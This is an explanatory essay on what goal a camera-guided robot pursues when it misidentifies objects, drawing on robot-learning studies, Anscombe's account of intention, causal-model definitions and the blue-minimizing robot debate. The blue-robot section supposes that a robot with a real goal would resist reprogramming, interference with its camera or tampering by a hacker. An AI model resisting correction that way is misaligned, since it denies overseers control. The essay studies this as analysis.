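# Specifying the goal of a vision-guided AI agent that misidentifies objects

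## A robot that takes one object for another

A vision-guided agent is a robot or other machine that uses camera images to choose its own actions. A person usually gives it an object to act on, such as a ball to follow or a cup to fetch. Images do not always show clearly what a thing is, so the agent sometimes takes one object for another, which makes it hard to say what its goal was. The goal might be the object the person asked for, the object the agent's software registered, the object the agent physically reached, or whatever result its training rewarded. These four usually coincide when the agent identifies objects correctly, but they differ after a mistake. Philosophers of action, control engineers and researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) have each proposed ways of choosing among them.

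### The football camera at Inverness

In October 2020, Covid rules kept supporters out of Inverness Caledonian Thistle's home football match against Ayr United, so more than 1,600 people watched a stream from an unmanned camera made by Pixellot. According to STV News' *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match* (2020), the camera intermittently tracked the bald head of a linesman, John McCrossan, instead of the ball. The Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head* reports that viewers missed some of the play, including the build-up to Ayr's goal. Pixellot later told The Verge that the head looked like the ball, that the camera's angle made the head seem to be inside the pitch, and that the yellow match ball added to the confusion, as relayed in Forziati's *AI’s Confusion Over a Bald Head Demonstrates One Area Where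 Artificial Intelligence Needs Improvement* (2020).

It is natural to say that the camera's target that afternoon was the ball. The club, ICTFC, had advertised "in-built, AI, ball-tracking technology", and Pixellot treated the episode as a fault to repair. Yet for some stretches of the match the camera followed McCrossan's head. An observer who knew nothing about football and logged only the camera's movements would correctly write "the head" for those minutes, but the log would be a poor guide to the next match, which would have a different linesman.

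"Whatever looks like a ball" describes what the camera followed in both stretches. It also implies that if McCrossan put on a hat, as several viewers proposed, the camera should return to the play. "Looks like" has to mean similar by the software's measure, since the viewers who complained could tell the head from the ball. On Pixellot's account, that measure seems to have included position as well as appearance. On this description, the camera was following its target throughout, and Pixellot's repair changed the target instead of making the camera better at following it.

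Even "the ball" was a proxy for the action. The Broadcast Bridge's *Can Automated Production Replace the Sports Camera?* explains that automatic cameras follow the ball because the production is meant to capture the action, and the ball is usually at the center of it. If a camera stayed on a ball lying out of play while two players fought on the halfway line, it would follow its instruction but miss what the audience wanted to see.

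### States, observations, policies and rewards

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a few standard terms that engineers use to describe such machines. The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment, including facts that no sensor picks up. The *observation* is what reaches the agent, for instance one camera frame. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a number called the *reward* scores the step. The *policy* is the agent's rule for turning the history of observations and actions into the next action, or into probabilities over possible actions.

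An environment is *partially observable* when the agent's observations do not determine the state. Two kitchens, one with a mug on the left of the counter and one with a bowl there, can produce the same picture from a bad angle. A policy whose only input is the picture will then behave the same way in both.

In this notation the reward at time *t* is $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $s_t$ is the state before the action, $a_t$ the action and $s_{t+1}$ the state after it. The formula does not include the agent's observations, so a mistake reduces its reward whether or not the agent can detect it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a mining robot that must deliver gold but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. At one spot the robot estimates a 0.6 probability of gold, but the ground holds only pyrite, which earns no reward when delivered. They also assume that the true reward is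 available only during training, so the robot cannot use it to correct mistakes once it is at work.

A *programmed* agent follows rules that a person wrote, so a reader can find its target in the code, for example in an instruction to turn towards the region with the highest ball score. A *trained* agent runs on a neural network with numerical settings adjusted by an optimisation procedure. In reinforcement learning the procedure raises the reward; in imitation learning it brings the network's movements closer to recorded human demonstrations. The finished network contains no line that specifies a target. The Inverness camera probably mixes the two kinds. The Inverness Courier calls it "programmed" to stay on the ball. Pixellot uses processors made by Nvidia, and Martin's post on Nvidia's blog, *Pixellot Scores a Goal for Amateur Sports by Automating Video Analysis*, describes neural networks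 trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of sports video.

### The red mug and the red bowl

A person tells a kitchen robot to put the red mug in the sink. A red bowl stands beside the mug, and the robot's vision system misidentifies the bowl as the mug. The robot puts the bowl in the sink.

The *requested object* is the one the person meant, the mug. The *represented object* is what the robot perceives the thing in front of it to be, here a red mug. The *acted-on object* is the bowl. (Philosophers make a related distinction between an intentional object, the thing as the agent conceives it, and a material object, the thing actually there.) The person's intended outcome was a mug in the sink. The actual outcome is a bowl in the sink and a mug still on the counter, although the robot may have recorded "mug in sink".

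In some robots, an engineer can inspect all three objects separately. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes one such system, which picks out a user's belongings from similar items. A matching step compares the candidates and highlights one in the image. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, then handles the highlighted item. In one type of failure, the matching step scores a lookalike above the user's real possession, so the highlight lands on the lookalike and the robot goes to it. In another, the highlight is on the right object in one camera's view and on a lookalike in the other's, so there is no single represented object.

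What training rewarded is a further candidate, and it need not mention mugs at all. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ProgVLA*, trained a small vision-language-action model on ten tasks, one of which was to pick up a red cup and place it in the sink of a toy kitchen. People steered the arm through each task 50 times, and training adjusted the network to reproduce their movements. A progress score helped to decide how much weight each recorded moment received:

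$$r_t = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{T-t}{500}\right)$$

Here *T* is the step at which the recording ends, so the score depends only on how much of the recording remains, not on what the gripper holds. Kim and colleagues assume that every recording ends in success, so the cup affected the training signal only because the operators moved the arm towards it. The robot completed the red-cup task in 8 of 10 trials. Over all ten tasks it failed in 32 of 100 trials, and in 4 of those failures it grasped the wrong object, each time a soft toy sea animal other than the one named.

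Training can also teach a robot a habit that matches the request only by coincidence. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a simulated coffee-making task with two objects, one above the other. During training, the word "red" had accompanied a downward movement. The experimenters then moved the red object to the top. GR00T-N1.6, a robot model from Nvidia, reached for the correct object in every trial when the instruction used "top" or "bottom", but in only 5% of trials when it used "red" or "blue". A model that saw colours badly should score near 50%, the rate for guessing between two objects. A score of 5% suggests that the model was following a rule, and the paper interprets this as "red" triggering the downward movement without any check against the image. If a kitchen robot had formed a similar habit in sessions where the red mug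 always stood on the left, then when asked for the red mug it would reach for a bowl on the left without having taken the bowl for a mug or anything else.

### Three ways for perception to fail

In the running example, the robot locates the bowl correctly but misidentifies it. Clutter makes wrong-object grasps common. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) had five robot models pick up one object from among others in simulated homes, and counted a trial as a success only if the gripper lifted the requested object. The best model succeeded in 18% of trials. With five or more other objects close by, success fell by over half compared with none, and in cluttered scenes the models acted on the wrong object about 30% of the time. Guru and colleagues conclude that perception is a weakness. That is likely, but their categories are based on where the gripper went, so they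 do not show whether a model misread the object or, like the coffee-making robot, never connected the word to the image.

An agent can also identify the type of object correctly but choose the wrong one among several similar objects. In an episode from *World Action Agent* (2026), the task specified a patterned bowl on a cabinet. The agent lost track of it, moved toward a different bowl on the stove, and later tried to grasp a ramekin.

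An agent can instead name the object correctly but misjudge its position. In a case from *World Action Agent*, the agent judged that both gripper fingers overlapped the sides of a pudding box, but a side view showed the box offset from them, and the gripper closed on nothing. The agent recognised the miss but spent the rest of the episode on similar attempts. Location errors often end in near misses, but with a bowl next to the mug, a location error can look like a naming error to an observer. If the robot estimates the mug's position fifteen centimetres too far to the right, the gripper closes on the bowl, even though the robot never classified the bowl as a mug. *TAG* (2026) groups the two results together, describing plausible grasps that land slightly off target or on the wrong object.

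The remaining error is seeing an object that isn't there. Suppose someone has taken the mug out of the kitchen, and the robot sees a mug in a reflection on the counter. It reaches for the mug, and its gripper closes on air. The requested mug is somewhere else in the house, and the robot represents a mug on the counter, but it acts on no object at all. If we define the robot's goal as the object it acts on, we can't say what its goal is in this case.

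Researchers test for this weakness by removing the target. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes trials in which the table holds one object, the instruction names a different kind of object, and the robot succeeds only if it picks up nothing. In a test on a physical arm, *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that a model trained to put a lemon in a basket grasped another object when the lemon was missing, and grasped at air when the table was empty. The air grasp is weak evidence that the model saw a lemon that wasn't there, because the same model reached for coordinates memorised in training when the experimenters moved an object to an unfamiliar place. It may have been replaying a movement.

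### Training, testing and fault

The kitchen robot's trainer must turn one of these definitions into a score. If the score depends on the true state, the robot gets no reward for putting the bowl in the sink, and further reinforcement learning should make the act rarer. If the score relies on the same mistaken perception as the robot, the act earns full reward and becomes more common with further learning. Using a separate judge doesn't remove the problem, because judges also misperceive. Guru and colleagues tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, on sorting recordings of robot attempts into success or one of four kinds of failure. The best model averaged 51.6% correct. When the gripper had touched nothing, some of the models, including Gemini 3.1, reported contact more than half the time.

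The bowl episode was both a failed delivery and a competent grasp, and how a measure of success weighs the two affects which repair a tester tries. *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that first checks whether the robot has fixed on the right object, then whether its movement has stalled. If the object is wrong, the system searches the scene again, and if the movement has stalled, a simple corrective routine takes over. With the monitor, the average success rate of OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, rose from 45.9% to 78.7% across ten sets of altered simulated tasks. The system also includes a separate object detector, so the gain can't be credited to the diagnosis alone.

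It is harder to say who is at fault. After the Inverness match, some supporters wanted bald officials to wear wigs, others wanted a human camera operator, and a local football writer called the club "merely the unlucky host". The Scottish Professional Football League spoke of "wandering cameras" and referred the matter to Pixellot. The kitchen case also allows several answers. If the robot's goal was the requested mug, the robot failed, and the complaint is against its maker. If its goal was the represented object, the part that moves the arm did its job, and the complaint is only against whoever supplied the perception. If training rewarded any red thing in the sink, every part may have worked as trained, and the complaint is against the people who chose the reward or who never put a red bowl in the training scenes.

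## What an agent is aiming at when it is mistaken

Who is at fault for the bowl depends partly on what the robot was aiming at, and ordinary speech allows two answers about its aim. Anscombe's 1965 essay on perception, "The Intentionality of Sensation", uses the example of a hunting accident to explain how both can be true. The essay is included in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (Anscombe, 1981).

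### The stag and the father

A man aims at and shoots what he thinks is a stag, but it is his father. A witness reports, "He aimed at his father." Anscombe calls the report ambiguous. It is true if it means that the thing in his sights was his father, and false if it means that he intended to shoot his father.

The ambiguity arises because aiming works like intending. People intend what they do only under some of its true descriptions. Someone may mean to use a pen without meaning to use Smith's pen, although the pen is Smith's. The description can be vague, as when a person means to put a book on a table but has no particular spot in mind. It can also fail to match what the person does, as in a slip of the pen. Anscombe finds the same features in the objects of verbs such as "aim at", "worship" and "think of", but not in those of "bite", because nobody can bite a thing that doesn't exist.

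The *intentional object* of the man's aim is given by a description under which he aims, here "a stag". The *material object* is the real thing that he took for a stag, his father. His father would still be the material object if the shot had gone wide. Anscombe gets from one to the other in steps:

1. Take the description under which the man aims, "a stag", and check whether it fits anything in the situation. It does not.
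2. Look for another description under which he is aiming that does fit something there. Anscombe suggests "that dark patch against the foliage".
3. Find out what that thing is. The dark patch is his father's hat, with his father's head in it.
4. Any true description of that thing, including "his father", now gives the material object.

The second step needs a description that guides the man's aim. "The tallest man in the village" might also describe his father, but that description did not guide the man's aim.

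An aim can have an intentional object but no material one. Anscombe describes a man who is totally hallucinating, fires at something in the hallucinated scene and happens to hit his father. She denies that the father was the material object of his aim.

Anscombe also raises a difficulty with the procedure. The dark patch is something the man sees, and what people see need not describe anything real. A person with bad eyesight may see only a shiny blur where her watch lies. The watch is not a blur, yet it seems right to say that she sees it. Anscombe answers that part of the description still fits, because the watch is shiny and is where she sees the blur. A causal link is not enough, because if the watch somehow caused her to see a red triangular blur in a different place, she would not be seeing the watch. For doubtful cases, Anscombe mentions the practical check of moving the thing to see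 whether the blurred image moves too.

### Reaching for the bowl, fetching the mug

Unlike the forest, where no stag stood in front of the hunter, the kitchen contains a real red mug, which stands beside the bowl. "The red mug" fits something at the first step, so the procedure seems to stop at the mug, even though the arm is moving towards the bowl. Anscombe's later wording helps because it requires the description to fit something that stands "in a suitable relation" to the agent. The description guiding the arm is closer to "the red mug there", where "there" picks out a region of the camera image. No mug is there, so we next try "the red thing there", which fits the bowl. The bowl is therefore the material object of the reach.

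The target also depends on which verb describes the action. A hunter who has followed one stag all morning can still be hunting that stag when he aims his rifle at his father. Likewise, the robot can be fetching the mug while it reaches for the bowl. People who disagree about the robot's target may simply have different verbs in mind.

The material object can also differ from the acted-on object, as these variations on the kitchen case show:

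| What goes wrong | Intentional object | Material object | Acted-on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the bowl for the mug | red mug | bowl | bowl |
| The robot recognises the mug but places it too far to the right | red mug | mug | bowl |
| The robot takes a reflection for a mug | red mug | reflection | none |
| A corrupted image yields a mug where nothing stands, and the gripper hits a glass | red mug | none | glass |

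The reflection has a material object because "that red shape on the counter" describes something real. Only the corrupted image matches Anscombe's case of total hallucination.

### A definition based on cause and effect

Anscombe's procedure relies on someone to supply the descriptions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) instead define intention using a model of causes and effects, so that a reader can calculate what an agent intends.

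They use a *structural causal influence model*, which is a diagram of variables with arrows running from causes to effects and no loops. One variable is the agent's decision, others are utilities (the scores the agent tries to raise), and the rest are facts about the world. A formula computes each variable except the decision from the variables with arrows into it and some random input. A *setting* is one draw of all the random inputs.

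Such a diagram can describe the world as it is or as the agent takes it to be. Ward and colleagues base intention on the agent's version, its *subjective model*. In the simplest form of their definition, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made that action as good as the one the agent chose.

In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect.

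An accident is different, because the agent's model does not include the outcome as an effect of the action. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are two people, and he gains nothing from the pedestrian's death. Ward and colleagues conclude that he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. Like the hunter, Louis did not know who was in front of him, but the hunter meant to hit what he hit.

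The full definition compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$ that it could have followed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side of the inequality is the expected utility of the policy. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative when, in the settings *W*, the variables *Y* take the values $\pi$ would have given them. The agent intended those values if the inequality holds and no smaller choice of *Y* and *W* satisfies it. Without the second condition, Bob could add Alice's car to the list of guaranteed outcomes and it would count as intended.

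Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path of arrows from the decision to a utility. They also prove that the decision must be an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own model, though not necessarily in reality. A mistaken agent can therefore intend an outcome it has no chance of bringing about.

### The mug example in numbers

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for a mug in the sink and nothing for anything else, and its attempts to move an object succeed 8 times in 10. The bowl is on the left and the mug is on the right. The vision system has swapped their labels, and the robot's model assigns no probability to the labels being wrong.

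| Option | Expected points in the robot's model | Expected points in the true model |
|---|---|---|
| Move the left object | 8 | 0 |
| Move the right object | 0 | 8 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 |

The robot moves the left object. We can test whether it intended to get a mug into the sink by assuming that a mug would end up there even if the robot stayed still, in only those settings where moving the object would have put one there. Staying still would then be worth 8 points, the same as moving, so the robot intended that outcome.

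"The left object in the sink" passes the same test, because in the robot's model the left object is the mug, so guaranteeing that the left object ends up in the sink guarantees that the mug does. Like "the dark patch" in Anscombe's example, "the left object" is a description under which the robot aims, and it is also true of the actual bowl. "The bowl in the sink" fails because in the robot's model the bowl is the object on the right, which stays on the counter when the robot moves the left one. If the robot also expects its elbow to knock a spoon to the floor, that fall is a side effect, because staying still would score 0 points even if the fall were guaranteed.

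The result is different under the true model, where moving the left object is worth 0 points, the same as staying still, even when no outcomes are guaranteed. The smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality is therefore the empty set, and an engineer who tested the robot against the true model would conclude that it had intended nothing.

The definition in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives yet another answer. It counts a set of states as intended if the agent's policy makes reaching it as probable as any policy could. The robot's policy puts the bowl in the sink with probability 0.8, which is the maximum, so that outcome counts as intended. Putting the mug in the sink doesn't count, because the policy does so with probability 0 when 0.8 was possible. The definition covers only agents that know their environment perfectly, which excludes the kitchen robot, but the example shows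 how much its results depend on that assumption.

Uncertain labels also complicate Ward and colleagues' definition. If the robot gives the left object a 70% chance of being the mug, moving it is worth 5.6 points and moving the right object 2.4, so the robot still moves the left object. But under the definition, it now intends a mug in the sink only in settings where the left object is the mug, which excludes the actual kitchen. A robot that was certain the left object was the mug would have intended the mug without qualification. It seems odd for a little doubt to make that difference, since both robots act for the same reason. Asking what the robot intended across its whole model, rather than in the actual setting, avoids the problem.

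### Formal work since 2025

More recent formal accounts treat description and mistake separately. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, develop a logic in which a person can intend one thing without intending another that she knows to be equivalent. In one of their examples, a citizen pays her taxes in a monarchy where the ruler always spends tax money on ceremonies. She knows that paying her taxes is equivalent to funding ceremonies, yet she intends only to pay. Khaitovich and Özgün's explanation is that she controls whether she pays but not how the ruler spends the money. Under Ward and colleagues' test, she also does not intend to fund the ceremonies, because they are not a means to anything she wants. Neither the hunter nor the robot knows the relevant equivalence. Khaitovich and Özgün attribute such cases to gaps in knowledge and concentrate on cases where the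 agent knows everything relevant.

*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) builds on *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024), an earlier attempt to bring Anscombe's ideas into causal modelling. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. For example, to find out why someone smokes, an experimenter would remove the pleasure and see whether the smoking stops, then remove the tar deposits and see whether it continues.

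Compagno and Zennaro's account assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system. They explicitly set aside a person who turns on a heater after wrongly predicting a cold room, and the same assumption excludes the kitchen robot. For agents with imperfect knowledge, they refer to Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (2025). Compagno and Zennaro also object that approaches like Ward and colleagues' put the agent inside the causal system, which blurs the line between what the system does by itself and what the agent does to it. They further object that such approaches create causal loops, but this does not seem to apply to Ward and colleagues, whose diagrams have no loops by definition.

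### Whether a neural network acts under descriptions

The hunter could have told the witness that he was aiming at a stag. A robot's neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to "the red mug". If so, the robot has no intentional object, and its subjective model is something that the observer made up. (The blue-minimizing robot, an imagined machine that shoots at whatever its camera registers as blue, raises the same doubt.)

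Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, provide evidence for this objection. They describe a trained robot model that reliably put a can of soup into a basket, but dropped the soup on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. They then recorded a model's internal activity during one task and copied it into the same model while it faced a different scene. One model, π0.5, repeated the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, while two others did so in 52.1% and 57.0%. In a test with a physical arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres and replayed the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, where it picked up another block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing. By Anscombe's check, the arm was not reaching for the object, because moving the object did not change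 where the arm reached.

The soup is better evidence than the replays because Grant and colleagues overwrote activity in the part of the network that generates movement. They conclude that an earlier part selects what to do and the movement part then ties it to coordinates, so the movement part could hold only coordinates even if the network had correctly identified the object.

Other experiments have found something closer to descriptions. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a robot model had to pick up one of two objects at opposite ends of a table. The experimenters edited the network's internal activity at the noun in the instruction, at patches of the camera image, or at the point where the network reads out a movement. Each kind of edit turned the predicted reach towards the other object, although the image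 and the instruction stayed the same. Edits at the noun, the image patches and the readout point reproduced about 84%, 85% and nearly 100% of the effect of replacing all the activity at the same place. This suggests that the network keeps the name of the requested object, the appearance of the scene and the destination of the arm at least partly separate. If so, an engineer might be able to trace the stage at which the network confused a bowl with a mug. But the experimenters caused these errors deliberately, so the result does not show what the stages contain when a robot makes a mistake by itself.

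Reading descriptions out of a network is easier than showing that the network uses them. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of OpenVLA to predict statements such as "should move towards bowl 1". The classifiers were over 90% accurate in most layers. But the researchers took the correct answers from the simulator and used only successful episodes, in which the model moved towards the bowl it should have. The results therefore can't show whether the classifiers detected the model's view of the scene or the scene itself. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes probing, which tests whether a network contains some information, from steering, which tests whether changing that information changes what the robot does, so only steering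 gives evidence about the description under which a robot acts.

Another reply uses no inner descriptions. *The structure of intentional action* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2026) proposes five measures of how intentional an action is, all calculated from the agent's actions and surroundings. One measures how much the surroundings reduced the likelihood of the action. But the paper leaves the content of the goal largely open, so a high score for the kitchen robot would not show whether its target was the mug or the bowl.

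Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition that does address content. An observer brings about an outcome in the real world and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the kitchen, someone would put the mug in the sink beforehand. If the robot then left the bowl alone, it had intended for a mug to be in the sink. If it moved the bowl anyway, it might have had another aim, or its camera might have missed the mug there.

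Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their subjective definition for agents that choose the best policy under every change to the environment and switch policies only when the new one is strictly better. A robot that misreads a clear image does not meet these conditions, so the proof does not cover it. The test is still useful for such a robot, but the observer also has to check what its vision system registered.

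### Whether the definition excuses every error

If an agent's intention depends on its model, a bad enough model seems to excuse anything the agent does. On this view, a robot that mistakes a cat for a towel and puts it in the washing machine intends only to wash a towel.

One answer is that someone can be to blame for an outcome that nobody intended. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines a degree of blameworthiness separately from intention and combines both with actual causation to judge moral responsibility. It defines blameworthiness and intention relative to what the agent believes, however, so a critic can still ask whether the agent, or the company that trained it, should have had better beliefs. The definition of intention does not answer that question or determine whether the robot succeeded.

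The same excuse also covers agents who are not mistaken. Bob knew about Alice's car but did not intend to destroy it. Ward and colleagues capture what lawyers call direct intent, which covers only results that the agent wants. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain, so someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the deaths on board. A court or regulator that relied on direct intent alone would excuse both Bob and the robot.

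The excuse also depends on what the agent's model contained. The kitchen robot's maker has to show that the robot labelled the left object as the mug, which would make moving it worth 8 points. If the log shows the label "bowl", moving the object was worth nothing under the stated scoring, and the maker needs another explanation.

Such a log may not exist for a trained network. Ward and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, which would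 make the case like that of Louis and the pedestrian. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the mention of C-4 led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. Only the first reading excuses GPT-4, and the conversations alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

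## Whether a machine fooled by its camera has a goal

Anscombe's procedure and Ward and colleagues' definition both assume the agent has a goal. But a machine might misread its camera without having one. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that this is true of a simple imaginary robot.

### The hologram and the lens

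The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and measures how blue the image is. If the amount of blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at whatever appears blue and then moves on. Someone watching would probably conclude that it exists to destroy blue things, perhaps cancer cells marked with blue dye or terrorists in blue uniforms.

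Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, and it does the same on every later visit. If its goal were to reduce the amount of blue, it should have destroyed the projector.

Next, someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots yellow things.

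Finally, Alexander gives the robot human-level intelligence in a side module, which learns about the robot only by watching what it does. The module can learn how projectors work and notice that the robot is now shooting yellow things, and it may even be horrified. The robot keeps shooting the same things because its firing program has not changed.

The argument has five premises:

1. The program accounts for everything the robot does, which is to fire at whatever registers as blue.
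2. A robot with the goal of reducing blue would adapt to changed circumstances by destroying the projector and resisting or removing the lens.
3. This robot does neither, even with a module that understands projectors and lenses.
4. An observer could rewrite the goal to fit these cases, for instance by limiting it to what the current visual system represents as blue and making an exception for holograms. But that would be like overfitting a curve to data.
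5. The robot's builders may have had a goal, but the goal was theirs, and writing the code did not pass it on to the robot.

Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". In the comments on the post, he defends the second premise by arguing that a robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, since more terrorists would then survive. The blue robot, by contrast, would let anyone reprogram it.

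### Objections to the argument

A commenter named Richard rejected the second premise. He relied on control theory, which studies systems that correct deviations from a set value. In the surroundings the robot was built for, its shots destroy blue objects. The robot therefore controls the number of blue objects, the set value is zero, and firing brings the number closer to zero. A hologram is a disturbance that the robot can't overcome, but the robot is still a control system, and in Richard's view that is enough for it to have a goal.

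Richard compared the robot to a thermostat. If someone puts a candle next to the thermostat's sensor, the rest of the room gets colder while the sensor stays at the set temperature. He meant that such interference reveals little about how a system normally works. But the candle also makes the sensor's temperature differ from the room's, and control theory alone does not settle which of the two is the thermostat's goal.

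Another commenter suggested that a control theorist would say the robot's goal is to minimize its perception of blue. Alexander answered that a robot with that goal would shoot its own camera once and then stay still. The commenter replied that a system can have a goal without pursuing it efficiently. Alexander eventually accepted that the robot has goals in Richard's sense but maintained that they are "not context-independent and reflective". Much of their disagreement was therefore about what "goal" means.

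The intelligent module does little to support the third premise, because it has no control over the laser. One commenter said that if this program replaced his motor cortex, he would conclude that he had lost control of his body, not that he now cared only about blue. The module's knowledge is therefore no evidence of what the robot would do if that knowledge could guide the laser.

Several commenters disputed the fourth premise by proposing simpler goals. One suggested that the robot prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. This correctly predicts what the robot does with the hologram and the lens, so it is not overfitting. But it describes a rule for acting, not a result the robot tries to bring about. If someone held up a blue-tinted mirror, the robot would shoot itself, even though that would permanently end its shooting.

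Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) offers a way to tell rules from goals. One program plays tic-tac-toe by searching ahead for the best move, and another looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to any competent opponent. For Shah, a goal is something that lets an observer predict behaviour in new situations like this one. But "follow this table" also predicts the second program's behaviour, and Shah admits having no theoretical reason not to call it a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which would also count against statistical tests for it.

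The fifth premise depends on someone having written the program by hand. Armstrong's version of the robot revises its goal as it learns. In *The blue minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), Armstrong asks what would change if training had rewarded the robot for blasting blue objects. The reward would then be part of the robot's history as well as an idea in its builders' heads.

### Wei Dai's robot

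The strongest challenge in the discussion came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory. He replaced Alexander's robot with one that behaves in the same way but plans. It models the world as a flat grid of cells, each with its own colour, and it always predicts that shooting a blue cell will turn the cell some other colour. It assigns negative value to blue cells. Its rule for choosing an action *a* is roughly

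$$a^* = \arg\min_a B\big(f(\hat{m}, a)\big)$$

where $\hat{m}$ is the grid that the robot builds from its camera image, *f* predicts the grid that will follow the action, and *B* counts the blue cells.

Suppose the grid contains three blue cells, one of which comes from a hologram. The robot predicts two blue cells if it shoots the hologram and three if it does nothing, so it shoots. The next image still shows three, and the robot makes the same prediction.

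This robot chooses actions by their expected results, so "behavior-executor" no longer seems to describe it, although an observer could not tell it from the original robot. The example also weakens the second premise, because a robot can have a goal and still fail to protect it if its model leaves out the threat. This robot spares the projector because its model does not connect a grey cell to a blue one, and it accepts the lens because the grid does not include a camera.

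Wei Dai asked what this robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. Commenters gave three kinds of answer.

One answer was that the goal concerns the robot's model. The robot's goal is to take whichever action leaves the fewest blue cells according to its current model, and this rule may not correspond to any consistent set of preferences about the real world. For the kitchen robot, the target would be the mug as represented in its model. A commenter who favoured this approach added that the robot could do equally well by altering its camera to see less blue. That does not follow for the robot Wei Dai described, because its model does not include the camera and so cannot be used to predict that altering it would help.

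A second answer is that whether a robot has a goal depends on how its actions respond to their real effects, regardless of what it believes. Suppose an engineer replaces the laser with a harmless lamp. A robot with a goal in the real world should stop firing, since firing no longer achieves anything. Wei Dai's robot continues because its prediction never changes, so on this view it has no goal in our world, though it would have one in a world that really was a grid. If the kitchen robot identifies mugs correctly nine times out of ten, however, its movements usually depend on where the mug is, and an observer could reasonably say that it was also trying to get the mug the tenth time.

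A third group thought the question has no answer or doesn't need one. One commenter pointed out that the robot certainly doesn't care what it actually wants, whereas people do care and can answer when asked. A person faced with a strange new picture of the world might defer to a wiser version of himself. Another commenter replied that a robot could give the same thoughtful answer and then go back to shooting blue things. The question can reasonably stay open for an imaginary robot on a grid, but the owner of a kitchen robot has a practical reason to ask it, because the answer helps predict what the robot will do once someone repairs its camera.

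### What an internal state represents when it is wrong

If the robot's goal concerns its model, we still need to know what a blue cell in the model stands for. The robot was wrong about the hologram if the cell stands for a blue object, but not if it stands only for a pattern in the camera image. Philosophers of mind face the same question about brain states, and the simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it.

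The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* shows why this proposal fails, using the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Since paper caused the state, the proposal implies that the state represents "cat or crumpled paper", so the person made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Likewise, the kitchen robot's "mug" state would mean "mug or bowl" as soon as a bowl triggered it, and the robot could never misidentify anything. But as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues, a state that can't be wrong is not a representation.

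Many replies appeal to function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. A state could likewise have the function of registering cats and sometimes fail at it. Philosophers often test these accounts on the frog, which feeds itself by snapping at any small, dark thing that moves past its eyes.

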